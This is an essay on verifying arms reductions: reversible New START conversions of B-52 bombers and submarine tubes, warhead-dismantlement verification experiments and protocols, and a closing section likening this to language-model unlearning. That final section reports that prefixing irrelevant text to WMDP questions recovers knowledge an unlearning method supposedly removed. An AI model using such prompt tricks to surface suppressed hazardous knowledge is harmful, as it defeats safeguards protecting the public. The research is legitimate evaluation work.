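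Inspectors had two main opportunities to check a conversion. When a country converted its first item of a given type, it had to hold an exhibition to show what it had done and how to tell a converted item from an unconverted one. After each conversion, it also had to keep the bomber on the ground at a viewing site, or the submarine available at its base, for 30 days.

The treaty was stricter about accidental damage than about conversion. A damaged weapon stopped counting only if it was "disabled beyond repair", which, according to the analysis, meant partly that repair was too expensive to be practical. The analysis gives no such cost threshold for conversions, so a bomber that mechanics could cheaply restore still counted if it was damaged but not if it had been converted.

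### The two American conversions

Before the work on the B-52s began, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American bombers and ICBMs, said the change was "basically going to be a box" visible from outside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The command began the conversions in September 2015 and finished by March 2017. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) counts 30 converted aircraft in the active fleet, ten in long-term storage in Arizona and one lost in an accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that officials said they were converting the stored aircraft to avoid having to destroy them under the treaty.

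The most detailed public description of the work comes from a Russian letter of complaint, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes the letter's list of changes. Technicians removed an interconnection box and the "nuclear code enabling switch", presumably part of the equipment the crew uses to unlock a nuclear weapon. They mounted an "inhibitor plate" for the switch, removed the cable connectors and capped the wire bundles. Nothing on the list affected the engines, the wings or the bomb bay. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thinks the necessary wiring is probably still in the aircraft.

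The Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines each have 24 launch tubes. The Navy disabled four on each boat, leaving 280 of the original 336 usable. It sealed those tubes and removed some of their internal components, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

Together the conversions removed 97 launchers and bombers from the count, about an eighth of the treaty's limit of 800. The United States had 450 silos, 280 working tubes and some 65 nuclear bombers, or about 795 in all. If the 97 had still counted, its total would have been almost 900, well over the limit.

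### Russia's objection and the American reply

On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of using nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows the treaty's test. Russian officials complained that the Americans could undo the changes and that inspectors could not confirm the changes had worked. Scappatura and Tanter think the second complaint was about electronic equipment in the B-52's weapons bay, which inspectors could not test. Russia also worried about how to check regularly that the launch tubes were still disabled.

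The United States replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements. It had the better case on the first complaint. "Incapable" describes the bomber's state after the work, and the American analysis includes no requirement that the change be permanent. A B-52 without the switch and the box cannot use a nuclear weapon, even if a mechanic could refit both next month.

Russia's second complaint was stronger, because the treaty did require that the other side be able to confirm the result. An inspector who sees a plate and some capped wires can conclude that the Air Force has broken one connection between the crew's controls and the weapon. To conclude that the bomber cannot use nuclear weapons, the inspector also has to know that no other connection exists, which would take wiring diagrams or an electrical test. Still, cheating with a hidden circuit would have made little sense, because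 the United States openly kept 46 nuclear B-52s and did not have enough cruise missiles to fill those.

The two governments never publicly settled the matter. According to TWZ, it is unclear what further steps, if any, the US military took to satisfy Moscow. Russia agreed to extend the treaty in 2021 despite the complaint. After the treaty expired, it no longer mattered legally whether the 97 items should have counted, though it did matter how quickly the United States could bring them back.

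### Restoring the B-52s

American officials have since confirmed that Russia was right that the conversions can be reversed. In July 2024 Brian Knight, a manager in the Air Force's B-52 office, told reporters that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy". Air Force Times' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024) gives the service's estimate for about 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. The estimate may not include training and certifying the extra crews, but even several times that sum would be small compared with the cost of the upgrades already under way. GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, puts that cost at nearly $21 billion for 76 aircraft, or about $275 million each.

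In December 2024 President Joe Biden signed a defence bill that allowed, but did not require, the Air Force to reconvert the bombers once New START was no longer in force (Section 1626). If the Air Force chose to do so, it was to start by 7 March 2026, 30 days after the treaty expired, and finish by the end of 2029.

The deadline is so late because of the maintenance schedule, not the difficulty of the work. Each B-52 goes to a repair depot about every four years, and Knight said the Air Force could probably do the work during those visits. In an emergency, the Air Force could presumably do it much faster.

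Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the plan, saying it "would cost a great deal of money" and could interrupt the upgrades meant to keep the B-52 flying into the 2050s. The Air Force's estimate contradicts his claim about cost, but his concern about interruptions was reasonable. GAO found that ten of the 13 upgrade programmes had cost, schedule or performance problems, and that the depot's plans assumed the new engines would arrive on time.

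It is also unclear how much the United States would gain. Scappatura and Tanter calculate that reconverting the 30 active aircraft would raise the fleet's capacity from 920 cruise missiles to 1,520, at 20 per bomber. But the Air Force has roughly 500 missiles, which 25 bombers can already carry. For now, reconversion would let the Air Force spread the same missiles over more bombers, making the force harder to destroy on the ground. It would add weapons only once the Air Force had more missiles.

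### Reopening the launch tubes

Congress put more money into the submarines in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which provided $62 million to convert the launch tubes back after 1 March 2026. If that sum covers all 56 tubes, it comes to about $1.1 million each, seven times the figure for a B-52. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take "several months, if not years" and to meet significant opposition inside the government.

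Reopened tubes would need missiles too, and in 2022 the Navy left 60 of its working tubes empty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes that two submarines are in overhaul at any time, which would explain 40 of the empty tubes. The other 20 would have been on boats that could go to sea.

### Has anyone given the order?

There is no public sign that the United States has started to reverse either conversion. After the treaty expired, a Global Strike Command spokesperson told TWZ that the command could convert the entire B-52 fleet "if directed by the President", but would not comment on the posture of its forces. GAO's March 2026 list of B-52 upgrade programmes does not include reconversion, although the auditors note that the list omits some newer programmes. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article by a serving naval officer,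 still gave a figure of 20 operational tubes per submarine.

The evidence is better for the submarines than for the bombers, because Howard wrote seven months after the money became usable. But the Navy could have begun work on a boat in the shipyard without announcing it.

### Cut up, disabled or unloaded

New START treated a disabled bomber much like a destroyed one, although restoring it takes far less work than building a replacement. The table also includes a bomber that is simply not carrying weapons.

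| Bomber | What an inspector sees | Work needed to undo it | Time needed | Count under New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut up | A severed wing, tail or fuselage, visible to satellites for 60 days | Build another bomber | Years | None |
| Disabled | Missing parts, a plate and capped wires, open to inspection for 30 days | Refit the parts, at about $150,000 | By the end of 2029 for all 30, on the peacetime schedule | None |
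| Unloaded | An aircraft with no nuclear weapons on board | Load weapons from storage | Days or weeks | One bomber and one warhead |

New START required the owner to sever only one of the wing, the tail and the fuselage, whereas START I had required all three. But in practice a single cut away from an assembly joint is enough to ground an aircraft for good, and a satellite can confirm the cut. Boeing delivered the last B-52 in 1962, so the Air Force would have to replace a destroyed one with a B-21, the new stealth bomber. Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (2026) cites $89 billion in 2019 dollars for the first 100, or about $890 million each. That is almost 6,000 times the cost of restoring a disabled B-52, though the comparison is rough because the B-21 is a much more capable aircraft.

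The negotiators gave no credit for unloading a bomber because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. An inspector who looks into an empty bomb bay learns only that it is empty that day. If the negotiators had counted the weapons on board, as they did for missiles, every bomber would have counted as zero, so they assigned each one a single warhead instead.

The cost of returning a disabled B-52 to nuclear use is much closer to that of an unloaded one than a cut-up one, yet the disabled bomber counted as zero toward the limit. There was a reasonable argument for this. The United States wanted to keep the aircraft for conventional bombing, and without the option to convert them it would have had to scrap them, scrap something else or refuse the limit. Russia also benefited, because restoring 30 bombers takes longer than loading them and produces more signs for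 inspectors and satellites to detect. TWZ points out that nuclear-capable B-52s have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, which the others lack.

For submarines, the most lasting reduction will come from the Navy building fewer launch tubes. Twelve Columbia-class submarines with 16 tubes each, 192 in total, are due to replace the Ohio class. Howard observes that the shape of the hull fixes the number of tubes on each submarine for the roughly 50 years the class will serve. Although a shipyard can reopen a sealed tube on an Ohio, it cannot easily add one to a Columbia.

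Disabled weapons also need more checking than destroyed ones. A bomber in two pieces will stay that way even if nobody inspects it for ten years, but a technician could refit a switch the day after the inspectors leave. Confidence in a conversion therefore depends on repeat visits, and inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired.

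## Could the destruction of warheads have been verified?

To verify warhead destruction, an inspector has to find out whether an object is a real warhead, whether workers then took it apart, and whether the country has others somewhere else. Max Kampelman treated these three problems as one when he called the destruction of specific warheads "totally unverifiable" in 1987. Scientists have made good progress on recognising warheads and following them through dismantlement, but doing both does not show whether the country has hidden others.

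Suppose a country owns 1,200 warheads, declares 1,000 and hides 200. Inspectors correctly identify all 1,000 as real and follow each one through dismantlement without a mistake. The country still has 200 warheads, but the inspectors' records are the same as if it had owned only 1,000.

### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

The US government had tested warhead inspection twenty years before Kampelman spoke. In the 1960s it proposed that both superpowers dismantle weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses, 60,000 kilograms from the United States and 40,000 from the Soviet Union. To prepare, it held Field Test 34 (FT-34) from June to October 1967 at the four plants where it retired its own weapons. The results are in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had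 doubted the test's value, according to the Commission's internal memo, also titled *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967).

The organisers mixed 40 real weapons that were due for retirement with 32 fakes made from training weapons and conventional munitions, then divided the 72 objects into four identical batches. Military officers with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry played the foreign inspectors. They had to call each object real unless they could give a reason for thinking it fake. Classification specialists counted the secrets that each level of access exposed.

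| What the inspectors could do | Real weapons they called real | Fakes they caught | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

Inspectors who saw only the outside of the objects were right 48 percent of the time. Ten of every 18 objects were real, so they would have scored 56 percent by calling everything real. Even with X-rays, inspectors missed more than a third of the fakes. In a later paper exercise, specialists from the weapons laboratories identified every object correctly when they had full information about its disassembly. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the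 weapons were real.

The inspectors did much worse at checking the recovered metal. They analysed uranium and plutonium samples in laboratories that the hosts controlled, and the hosts cheated in 187 of 504 sample operations by swapping material or altering equipment. The inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because a machine malfunctioned or a technician made a mistake. A final team of three experienced laboratory scientists caught none. Weighing did not help much either. For one batch, the inspectors' figures for what went in and what came out differed by 800 pounds, which was only about 3 percent of the weight of an average batch but nearly as much as all the fissile material in an average batch.

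FT-34 therefore supports a narrower claim than Kampelman's: inspectors could verify the destruction of warheads, but only by learning how the warheads worked. The test was also harder than the INF case would have been, because the weapons arrived with no record of where they had been. An INF inspector could have picked a missile on duty at its base, where a fake warhead would have been useless to its owner, and watched technicians remove the nuclear device. The inspector would have had to choose without warning, since an owner with a week's notice could have fitted fake warheads.

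### A warhead on the Black Sea

In July 1989 the Soviet government let American scientists hold a radiation detector against a missile tube on the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two governments were arguing about sea-launched cruise missiles, whose nuclear and conventional versions often look identical, and the Soviets wanted to show that inspectors could tell them apart.

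In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report that the detector registered 393 counts per second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the open deck. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and 24 minutes of measurement clearly showed those of both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The scientists estimated that they could have identified both isotopes from about four metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) reports that a Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector also found the warhead. The crew could have hidden the warhead behind thick tungsten, but inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking into the tube or passing radiation through it.

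It is less clear how much the measurement revealed about the warhead. Fetter and his colleagues tried to work out its design and found that many designs fitted the data, with three to six kilograms of plutonium. They concluded that such measurements could not reveal sensitive details. But they had learned that the Soviets made weapons uranium from used reactor fuel, and their data did not fit a design with the uranium wrapped directly around the plutonium. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the publications from this experiment are probably still the most precise public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built. A cautious government could reasonably refuse to let inspectors record a full spectrum.

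Detecting the two metals also does not prove that an object is a warhead, because a crate with lumps of both would emit gamma rays at the same energies.

### Showing only pass or fail

An information barrier can protect the design by showing the inspector only an agreed result of the measurement, such as a green or red light. The equipment behind the barrier can run an attribute test or a template test. An attribute test checks the object against a short list of unclassified properties, such as containing more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A template test compares it with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The attribute test needs no reference, but anything with enough of the right metal will pass. The template test is much harder to cheat, as long as the reference is real.

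From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an attribute test for material from weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The equipment was to check that the container held plutonium, that it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and that the plutonium's total mass was above an agreed minimum. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated a similar system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component.

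The three parties chose not to verify that an object was a warhead or part of one, because that would have required templates, which raised greater security concerns. Inspectors could have confirmed that Russia had placed several kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium under permanent monitoring, but not that Russia had dismantled a weapon to get it. The designers also had a working rule, never formally adopted, that inspectors should be able to detect the loss of about one percent of the monitored stock, or 100 pits from a store of 10,000.

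By November 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. The technical group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the agency from doing the work. But the new Bush administration did not support the project, Putin's government was less keen than Yeltsin's had been, and the separate plutonium agreement of 2000 had already drawn attention away from it. Neither country ever submitted material under the scheme.

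An information barrier also has to satisfy both the host, who fears that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector, who fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Each would like to take the box home afterwards and examine it, but the host cannot let the inspector do so once the box has measured a warhead. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical boxes, from which the inspector picks one at random to use and another to take apart.

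### Following a warhead through the building

An inspector can confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without watching the work. Under the plan behind FT-34, inspectors would have searched the empty building, waited outside the fence while workers dismantled a batch of weapons, and then searched the building again. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, described a similar scheme to senators (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Military Implications of START I and START II*, 1992). Each side would tag and seal the other's warhead containers in storage, check the tags and seals when the containers reached the dismantlement plant, and place the recovered metal under international safeguards.

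Britain and Norway began testing such procedures together in 2007. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), a report by the independent organisation that observed the project, this was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without them had worked jointly on the problem. In the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British specialists playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation detectors to follow a mock bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, from room to room, while the hosts limited what they could see. The two countries also built an information barrier together, so that neither had to trust a device the other had designed alone.

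The exercise tested whether inspectors could be sure that the object leaving one room was the same one that arrived in the next. Because no real warhead was used, it could not test whether they would recognise one. Intact seals prove only that nobody has swapped the object, so inspectors could not rely on them to detect one that was fake from the start.

### A comparison that reveals nothing else

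An information barrier measures a secret and then hides it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In this method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a row of detectors. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a rough shadow picture of the warhead's secret interior. Before the inspection, the host privately loads each detector with the number of counts that a genuine warhead will block. The detectors are tubes in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so the preloaded and new counts add up, and there are no electronics to tamper with.

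Suppose that each detector would register 100 neutrons with nothing in the way, and that there are three detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's preload | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| **Total for the fake** | **120** | **100** | **100** |

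The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives a total of 100 at every detector, just as an empty beam would, so the inspector learns that the warhead matches but nothing about its shape. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector A, so the inspector sees a total above 100 there and can tell it is fake.

Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. If the expected count is 100, the typical variation is 10, so a fake that raises the count by 20 percent would produce 120, which might be chance. If the expected count is 5,000, the typical variation is about 71, and the same fake would produce 6,000, which chance could not plausibly explain. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand on a large enough count.

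The host could try to cheat by loading detector A with 50 instead of 70, which would bring the fake's total back to 100. To guard against this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead known to be genuine. The host supplies two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes with which object. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, there is a 50 percent chance that it ends up behind the genuine warhead, where detector A reads only 80 (50 + 30). The fake then gets the honest set and reads 120 (70 + 50).

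A cheating host therefore has a one-in-two chance of passing one round, but only a one-in-32 chance, about 3 percent, of passing five. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent. A host who gets caught also reveals some information about the objects, which is another reason not to cheat.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for larger groups. If n is the number of objects, including one reference, and β is the chance that a mismatch escapes notice, a cheating host's best chance of getting through one round is:

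1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch, this comes to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 percent. In this case, the host presents nine fakes with nine matching preloads and hopes that the one honest preload goes to the reference.

### Where does the first genuine warhead come from?

"You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). But the protocol cannot establish this, so if the reference warhead is a fake, every copy of it will pass.

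The usual proposal is for inspectors to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that they choose at random, since a country that put fake warheads on its deployed missiles would be disarming itself. They then have to make sure nobody swaps it between inspections, possibly for years. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) thought this would make verification significantly harder, although they liked the idea of letting inspectors choose the detectors at the last minute.

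The two sides must also agree on how large a difference counts as a mismatch. The method protects the host's secrets only if the inspector does nothing but count bubbles, because an inspector who could measure how radioactive the detectors had become might learn something about the preload.

### Experiments from 2016 to 2026

Philippe and his colleagues tested the idea without nuclear material, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. They hid a pattern of cubes under a metal hood, placed seven preloaded detectors behind it and aimed for about 1,200 bubbles in each. They tried one matching pattern and four altered ones. The matching pattern gave a flat result, and the method could detect patterns that differed significantly from the reference.

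Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a version that uses slower neutrons. Each isotope absorbs these strongly at particular energies, so the test can distinguish between uranium-235 and uranium-238, which look the same in an ordinary X-ray. The experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) protected the design with a filter in the beam. The inspectors do not know what the filter contains, so they can compare two objects measured through it but cannot work out what is in either one.

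The most recent work addresses whether inspectors can trust the electronics. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a digital information barrier may contain millions of components too small for an X-ray to show. They built theirs from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of these parts carry the raw signal. The barrier counts neutrons only at agreed energies and shows the total on a row of lights. In a trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for the genuine warhead, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

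Kowitt and his colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to certify the detector, the cables or the power supply. A stack of uranium plates is also much simpler than a warhead. Still, these experiments make it hard to argue that it is impossible in principle to recognise a warhead without learning its design.

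The 1987 negotiators had none of this equipment. They could have used seals, guarded exits and unannounced visits to missile bases. These measures would have given reasonable, but not complete, confidence that particular warheads were gone.

### South Africa and the search for missing bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh before President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993. IAEA inspectors therefore never saw an intact South African bomb or watched anyone dismantle one. They had to work out from the uranium how many bombs there could have been.

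Enrichment only concentrates the uranium-235 already in natural uranium, so all the uranium-235 that goes into a plant must come out in the product or the waste, or stay in the equipment. The inspectors went through years of daily operating records from the plant that had made the bomb material, measured what was left, and questioned people who had worked there. They also compared records of the uranium issued for each bomb with the amounts returned. They concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

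This kind of calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If a plant has left 100 tonnes of waste containing 0.45 percent uranium-235 rather than 0.40 percent, the waste holds another 50 kilograms of it, about as much as one South African bomb. An error of 0.05 percentage points could therefore hide enough material for a bomb or suggest a bomb that never existed.

South Africa kept the uranium under IAEA safeguards. Outside analysts estimate the remaining weapons-grade stock at about 220 kilograms, enough for roughly four bombs of the old design. Inspectors could be fairly confident that there were no hidden bombs, but the country still had the material that is hardest to make.

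The same method would be far less precise for the United States or Russia. South Africa had made its bomb material at one small plant, in little more than a decade, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, the measured stock was 2.8 tonnes smaller than fifty years of production records implied. Officials attributed the gap mostly to measurement errors and to metal left in pipes and waste. The missing amount would be enough for 700 weapons at four kilograms each. A foreign inspector had little chance of accounting for the plutonium more closely than the United States itself could.

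Physical evidence can narrow the uncertainty. In the 1992 hearing, von Hippel suggested joint projects in "nuclear archaeology", the study of old plants for signs of how much they produced. For example, neutrons gradually alter trace impurities in a plutonium reactor's graphite, so samples can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime.

### Declaring every warhead

The most useful step against hidden warheads would be for each country to list all the warheads it has. Any unlisted warhead would then be a violation, whereas under INF and START I, a spare warhead that an inspector found in a bunker would have been legal. Listing the warheads would not prove that the list was complete.

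Governments dislike such lists because they could tell an enemy where to aim. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a solution that builds on a 2005 report by the US National Academies. Each country would hand over a scrambled version of its records, which the other side could not read and the owner could not later change. If inspectors chose to visit a base, the owner would unscramble that base's entries, and the inspectors would compare them with what they found. The 2025 system also links successive entries so that inspectors can track individual warheads, and adds mathematical proofs that the entries comply with the treaty.

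A country could still leave 200 warheads off its initial list, and the mathematics would not reveal the omission. But it would have to keep those warheads away from every declared base for as long as the treaty lasted, and everyone guarding them would have to keep the secret.

Hiding 200 warheads would matter little if each side had 5,000, but a great deal if each had 300. Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that verification would have to become stricter as arsenals shrank. Cliff and his colleagues observe that treaties have not followed this pattern. START I had elaborate inspections, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had none of its own, and New START brought inspections back.

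### The Senate's condition of 1992

Joseph Biden attached a condition to START I to try to get information about whole stockpiles. It referred to "the numbers of nuclear stockpile weapons" on each side's territory and suggested monitoring them through reciprocal inspections and exchanges of data. The Senate approved the treaty with this condition on 1 October 1992.

At the hearing that August, John Warner, a Virginia Republican, doubted whether such monitoring was in America's interest and worried that it would delay START II. Strom Thurmond, a South Carolina Republican, doubted that giving the Russians complete access to the Pantex plant was in the national interest. Von Hippel replied that the condition required the president only to seek an agreement, and that Russia was willing. Its foreign minister had proposed in February that the countries exchange stockpile information.

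Von Hippel also pointed out a double standard. Congress was paying to help Russia dismantle warheads on condition that Russia let Americans verify the work and did not reuse the material in new weapons, but the Bush administration wanted to keep the right to reuse material from American warheads. So by 1992 the United States was asking Russia to accept the kind of checks on its warheads that Kampelman had said were impossible.

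The condition had little effect. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, but it did not require either side to destroy any warheads. In 1994 and 1995 officials discussed exchanging stockpile data, but Russia broke off the talks. Jesse Helms, who had attacked the INF Treaty for sparing warheads, was by then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In December 1995 he submitted the committee's report, *START II Treaty* (1995), which recommended START II.

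### Helsinki and the treaty that never came

The Helsinki summit of March 1997 came closest to a commitment to destroy warheads. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that START III would include measures on the transparency of warhead stocks and the destruction of warheads. In their joint statement, they gave the purpose as making deep cuts irreversible, including "prevention of a rapid increase in the number of warheads" (Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997)). Mendelsohn and Cerniello noted in *The Arms Control Agenda At the Helsinki Summit* that START III would be the first agreement to require the destruction of warheads as well as delivery systems.

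The Russian parliament had not approved START II. Many members objected that its ban on land-based missiles with several warheads would force Russia to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to keep level with the United States. The lower limits planned for START III would have eased this problem, but the Clinton administration refused to begin START III talks until Russia had ratified START II. In April 1998 Clinton told Congress that his officials were still developing options on warhead destruction and had made no decisions, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clinton Report on US-Russia Helsinki Joint Statement* (1998).

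The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, but on condition that the US Senate accept a set of agreements on missile defence. The Senate never voted on them. In June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. START III therefore collapsed over missile defence and the order of ratification, before the two governments had seriously tried to negotiate how to verify the destruction of a warhead.

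When Presidents George W. Bush and Putin negotiated the Moscow Treaty in 2002, Russia wanted a binding agreement, but the United States rejected any rule that would require the elimination of warheads taken out of service. It wanted to be able to return them to its deployed forces if conditions changed (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Better inspection equipment would not have overcome that objection.

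## What do tests of unlearning show about the knowledge left in a model?

The United States always knew which warheads it had kept and roughly how long it would take to remount them, but a developer whose AI model has "unlearned" something often can't be sure whether the knowledge is still there. The developer has to rely on tests, and different tests have given different results for the same unlearning method.

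People make two kinds of claim about unlearning. One is a mathematical guarantee that an edited model is almost the same as a model trained without certain data. The first method to give such a guarantee covered fairly simple models. The other, which is the usual claim for large language models, is that the model no longer shows certain knowledge when tested.

### A guarantee about data

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the guarantee its usual form. A removal procedure is certified if:

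e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ÷ P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

D is the training data and x is the record to remove. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖x) is a model retrained without x. M is the procedure that edits the original model. T is a set of possible models, and because training involves chance, P is the probability that the resulting model falls within T. The inequality has to hold for every T, D and x.

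The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. When ε is zero, they must be equal, which a developer can achieve by retraining from scratch. In several experiments, Guo and colleagues set ε to 1, which lets the ratio range from 0.37 to 2.72. If retraining had a 10 percent chance of producing a model with some feature, the chance with editing would have to be between 3.7 and 27.2 percent. A looser version of the definition adds a second number, δ (delta), to allow for a small probability that the bound fails.

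The procedure works for linear models, which add up weighted features of the input, trained with a convex loss, for which there is a single best set of weights. When someone asks for a record to be removed, the procedure estimates what the best weights would be without it and changes the model's weights to match in one step. In an experiment with a million photographs, the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, and each removal took less than 1/250 as much computation as retraining. The model's accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 percent.

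Part of that loss came from random noise, which the developer has to add during the original training to hide the small error in the one-step estimate. Even a tiny error can reveal that a record was in the training data. Suppose the record makes one weight non-zero, and retraining without it would leave that weight at exactly zero. A procedure that shrinks the weight to 0.001 produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the record was used.

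The guarantee did not cover models with non-convex losses, which include the neural networks behind language models. Guo and colleagues could certify only a linear layer on top of such a network, and only if the network had been trained on public data or with separate privacy protection. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites several later attempts to certify unlearning in deep networks. The language-model experiments in the rest of this section have no such guarantee.

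### Removing data and removing a capability

Even a perfect certificate of this kind covers only the data, so a model that was never trained on a novel could still summarize its plot if it was trained on reviews of the book.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the size of this effect by comparing a model trained on the Harry Potter novels and fan pages about them with a model trained on the fan pages alone. On questions about the novels, scored from 0 to 100 by how many words matched the right answer, the first model got 59.4 and the second got 28.9. In a similar comparison with BBC news articles, the scores were 63.9 and 33.1. The models that were never trained on the novels or articles therefore still got about half the score of those that were. Some of that may be chance overlap between words, but the fan pages also contain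 the story. The gap was much larger when the models had to continue the novels word for word, with scores of 99.8 and 14.3, because exact wording is hard to infer.

Whether 28.9 is good enough depends on the reason for the removal. An author who objected to the copying of the novels might accept it, but a government that wanted a model to know nothing about a weapon would not, because the model would still learn about the weapon from the remaining documents. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) makes the general point that retraining removes the effect of particular samples but can leave the concept in place.

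Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a single fact instead:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer to a question, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. The edited weights should look the same as they would if the true year had been 1949. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from the other information in the model.

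Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so researchers try to extract the knowledge instead. If they succeed without supplying it themselves, some of it must have remained, but if they fail, another attempt might still work. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts unlearning into three levels and puts most methods that use gradients, the usual way of adjusting weights, at the lowest. At that level the model stops producing the material under ordinary questioning but may still contain it.

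### Asking differently and looking inside

The easiest test is to rephrase the question. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried this on eight unlearning methods and three model families. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects close to dangerous ones. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right.

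One of the models, Zephyr-7B, scored 66.5 percent before unlearning. Two methods each lowered its score to about 30 percent: ELM, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals when the subject to be unlearned comes up. When the testers put irrelevant text in front of the questions, the ELM model's score rose to 57.3 percent, while the RMU model's hardly changed. The added text contained no biology, so the ELM model must have kept much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

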